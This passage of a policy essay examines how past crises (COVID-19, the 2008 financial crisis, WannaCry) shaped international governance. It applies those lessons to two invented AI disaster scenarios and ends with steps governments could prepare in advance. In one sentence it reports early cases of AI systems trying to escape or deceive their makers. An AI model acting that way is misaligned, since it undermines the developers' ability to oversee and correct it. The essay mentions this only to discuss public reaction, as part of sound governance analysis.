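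COVID-19 is their example of failure. In their account, governments disagreed about the origin of the virus and about whom to believe, and misinformation made the public resist emergency measures. The WHO was too weak to lead. Governments blamed each other and hoarded vaccines, even though they all had an interest in ending the pandemic. This left "little or no durable international architecture" for similar threats. They expect the same result from any crisis with a disputed origin, politicized experts and someone convenient to blame.

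The contrast between COVID-19 and the financial crisis is useful but overstated on both sides. On COVID-19, the paper discusses the Pandemic Agreement but not the amended IHR, which bind about 185 states and other parties. The financial crisis did not create a powerful central body. The Financial Stability Board cannot give orders to a government, and Basel III has legal force only where countries write it into their own laws. On the three predictions, the financial crisis led to much more national control and to important agreements, but it moved little formal authority to an international body.

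The larger difference was speed. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, about seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The G20 could move quickly because it was a small group. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too. In the pandemic negotiations, those countries had a veto and used it to ask for vaccines.

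The financial crisis also does not quite fit the idea that countries must be harmed equally and that none can be to blame. China's banks did not collapse as American and European ones did, and everyone knew the crisis had started in the United States. The American government cooperated anyway, perhaps because it helped write the rules. A powerful state may accept reform after causing a disaster if it has enough influence over the terms.

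The third case was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Britain then centralized its own response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. But the WHO had jurisdiction over COVID-19 and had existed for 72 years, so having an institution is not enough. If an institution must be strong before a crisis can strengthen it, the outlook for international governance of AI is poor.

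### What would be different about AI

After an AI disaster, most of the evidence would be on a company's servers. Investigators can copy digital records without travelling to the site, and records are easier to preserve than the animals in a market. But the company and its government would decide who saw them, much as China did in Wuhan. Even if everyone agreed on which model was responsible, they might disagree about what had gone wrong. In the discussion of Soares's post, Oliver Habryka predicted that people would settle on a narrow explanation, such as one company having a bad chief executive. Governments are more likely to reach agreement if the cause is clear and they draw the same lesson from it, whereas a dispute over the cause pushes them towards protecting themselves.

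*Harm to both the United States and China.* COVID-19 showed that harm to both countries does not guarantee cooperation. But the harm came at different times. China had largely stopped the virus at home by the spring of 2020, when deaths were rising rapidly in the United States, and each government could blame the other. Simultaneous harm would create more pressure for an agreement, though perhaps one that restricted other countries more than these two. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, the IAEA inspects countries that have promised not to build a bomb, while the recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons. The agency has stronger rights of inspection than the WHO has ever had, because the strongest states wanted to restrain the others. If an AI catastrophe frightened the United States and China, they might support similar inspections of other countries.

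*A central body to blame or enlarge.* No international agency has emergency powers over AI, so after an AI disaster governments would have no equivalent of the WHO to punish. They would also have only small beginnings to build on. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and in July 2026 it held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Several countries also have institutes that test AI models and work together on methods. Founding a new agency would be slow. Cihon and colleagues found that negotiations over new technologies are especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than others, and when companies know more than governments. Both conditions hold for AI. On balance, the lack of an existing body makes a strong one less likely in the first years after a disaster.

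In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, propose starting work now on an international agency. The agency would support safety testing and incident reporting and help governments regulate AI, but it would not license models. They say a coalition of willing states could begin without the United States and China.

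This would give governments something to build on after a disaster, but it could repeat the WHO's difficulty. An agency that collects incident reports but cannot stop anyone may be blamed for the first catastrophe it fails to prevent. Cihon and colleagues warn that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could discredit better proposals for years. The risk is smaller if the agency's founders are honest about how little it can do. Having such an agency would probably still be better than having none, because the SARS and Chernobyl reforms both relied on bodies and drafts that already existed.

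The two leading powers, the United States and China, have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They did this after weeks of public pressure for stricter regulation, without waiting for a catastrophe. But the United States had kept its controls on chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The channel supports the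 prediction of more agreements, but it involves no central body.

*A remedy that few countries have.* During the pandemic, a vaccine dose that went to one person could not go to another. But a company that writes a software patch can give it to the whole world at almost no cost, so a government gains nothing by being first in line, and the main reason for hoarding disappears. Getting people to use the patch may be harder. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many organizations had not installed it.

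Computing power is much more like vaccines. If the best defence against a hostile AI were another AI searching for weaknesses around the clock, countries would compete for the chips to run it, and the United States and China have most of them. Governments might also keep defensive models secret, because a model that can find flaws to repair can usually find flaws to attack. An AI disaster would therefore push countries towards cooperation if a patch could fix it, and towards hoarding if the defence needed scarce chips or secret models. In either case, the countries that had the remedy would not need a central body to get it.

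Serious pandemics usually come years or decades apart, and attention fades in between. Harmful AI incidents could come every few months, since many people use the same models and copy each other's methods. Repetition would keep the subject in the news and make it harder to dismiss each event as a freak accident, but people may also get used to it. *Will there be warning shots?* describes how the first reports of AI systems trying to escape or deceive their makers drew little reaction, and predicts that slightly worse cases will seem like nothing new.

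Frequent incidents mostly favour whoever can act at once. If a serious incident occurred every six months and new rules took as long to apply as the amended IHR, governments would face eleven more incidents before the rules took effect. National regulators and companies would have acted many times by then, and their measures might be hard to replace.

### An outage traced to one American model

Suppose an American company's AI agents manage computer networks in 40 countries. A faulty update makes them delete the settings that keep hospitals and payment systems connected, and services fail for three days. Several hundred patients die, nearly all outside the United States. China is almost untouched because its businesses use Chinese models. Within a week, independent engineers agree on what happened.

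The company would know about the fault first, as Chinese laboratories knew the genome first in January 2020. No worldwide treaty would oblige it or the American government to warn others. The new channel might carry a message to Beijing, but not to other countries. The company would also have a reason to keep quiet, since customers would leave once it admitted the problem. States have faced this incentive to keep quiet in every outbreak, and the IHR have never removed it.

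Many foreign governments would then act alone, ordering hospitals and banks to disconnect the agents whatever any international body recommended. Some would probably ban other American models too. These measures would resemble the travel bans of 2020 and 2026 and be about as hard to reverse. Supplying the fix would be much easier than supplying vaccines was, because the company would want everyone to install it.

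Blame would fall on the company and the American government. Other countries would ask for access to the company's records and for outside testing of its models. Washington might refuse on grounds of trade secrets and sovereignty, roughly the position China took over the Wuhan laboratories. But American companies earn money abroad, and foreign governments could refuse to let the agents back in without a test. The EU's market is large enough to make that threat believable.

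The most likely agreement would be narrow, perhaps a duty to report serious faults in AI systems that run essential services. Like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, it would impose little on each state and would not require anyone to settle the larger argument about advanced AI. Existing bodies might take on small new tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, for example, that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI. A new agency with power over American companies seems very unlikely, because the United States would have to accept it and would have suffered least.

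### A disputed disaster in both countries

Suppose electricity grids fail across large parts of the United States and China in the same winter week, and thousands of people die in each country. Traces of AI agents appear in both networks. American officials suspect the Chinese military, Chinese officials suspect the Americans, and some independent experts think criminals lost control of a model that anyone could download.

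The two governments would have a way to talk, which could be valuable in the first hours. Each could tell the other that it was not responsible, but neither could prove it without opening its military networks and secret models to a rival. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to the inner workings of its models, and the United States would probably be no more willing. A joint investigation might end like the one in Wuhan, with several possible explanations still open and many records missing.

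The remedy people wanted would depend on which explanation they believed. A government that believed in a deliberate attack would want retaliation and a stronger military AI of its own. One that believed in an accident would want safety rules for everyone. Those who blamed criminals would want to stop companies from publishing powerful models. Meanwhile, both countries would use their own chips and best defensive models to protect their own grids, and smaller countries would have to ask for help.

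The Pandemic Agreement's article on prevention is a hopeful precedent because it covers both farms and laboratories, so it applies whether a virus comes from animals or from a laboratory leak. The two powers could similarly adopt measures that make sense whatever caused the catastrophe, such as keeping AI agents away from power station controls or warning each other about escaped models. They could not easily agree to limit their most advanced systems, since each would suspect the other of cheating.

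A strong central body is still unlikely after such a disaster, but more plausible than after the American outage. If both governments believed that criminals or a smaller state had caused the blackouts, they would share a reason to control everyone else's access to chips and models. They might then create an inspectorate with real powers, though they would largely exempt themselves from it.

| Prediction | Outage traced to an American model | Disputed disaster in both countries |
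|---|---|---|
| More national control | Very likely, especially outside the United States | Almost certain, with a large military role |
| More international agreements | Likely, but narrow | Better warnings are likely; limits on advanced AI are not |
| A stronger central body | Very unlikely; a few new tasks for existing bodies | Unlikely, but possibly powerful if the two states create it to restrain others |

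These are judgements about invented events, and small changes to the events could alter the judgements. If the outage had also stopped payments in China and the United States for a month, it would look more like the financial crisis, and a broader agreement would be more likely. If a disputed disaster occurred during a military confrontation over Taiwan, even the warning channel might fail.

### What governments could prepare

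People who think a crisis is their best chance for international rules can improve the odds beforehand, and some of the work takes few resources. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance so that governments have them ready to use. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases that warm the climate, for which American officials had a draft ready years before other countries would accept it. A draft would help most after something like the American outage, when governments might agree on a narrow rule if it were already written.

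A draft would help less in the disputed disaster, where the two powers would lack evidence that both believe. They would have to agree in advance on who investigates, which records companies must keep and how a neutral team could examine those records without copying a secret model. They have a better chance of agreeing then, when neither knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. China had little reason to accept an inspection of its laboratories once other governments were blaming it for the pandemic.
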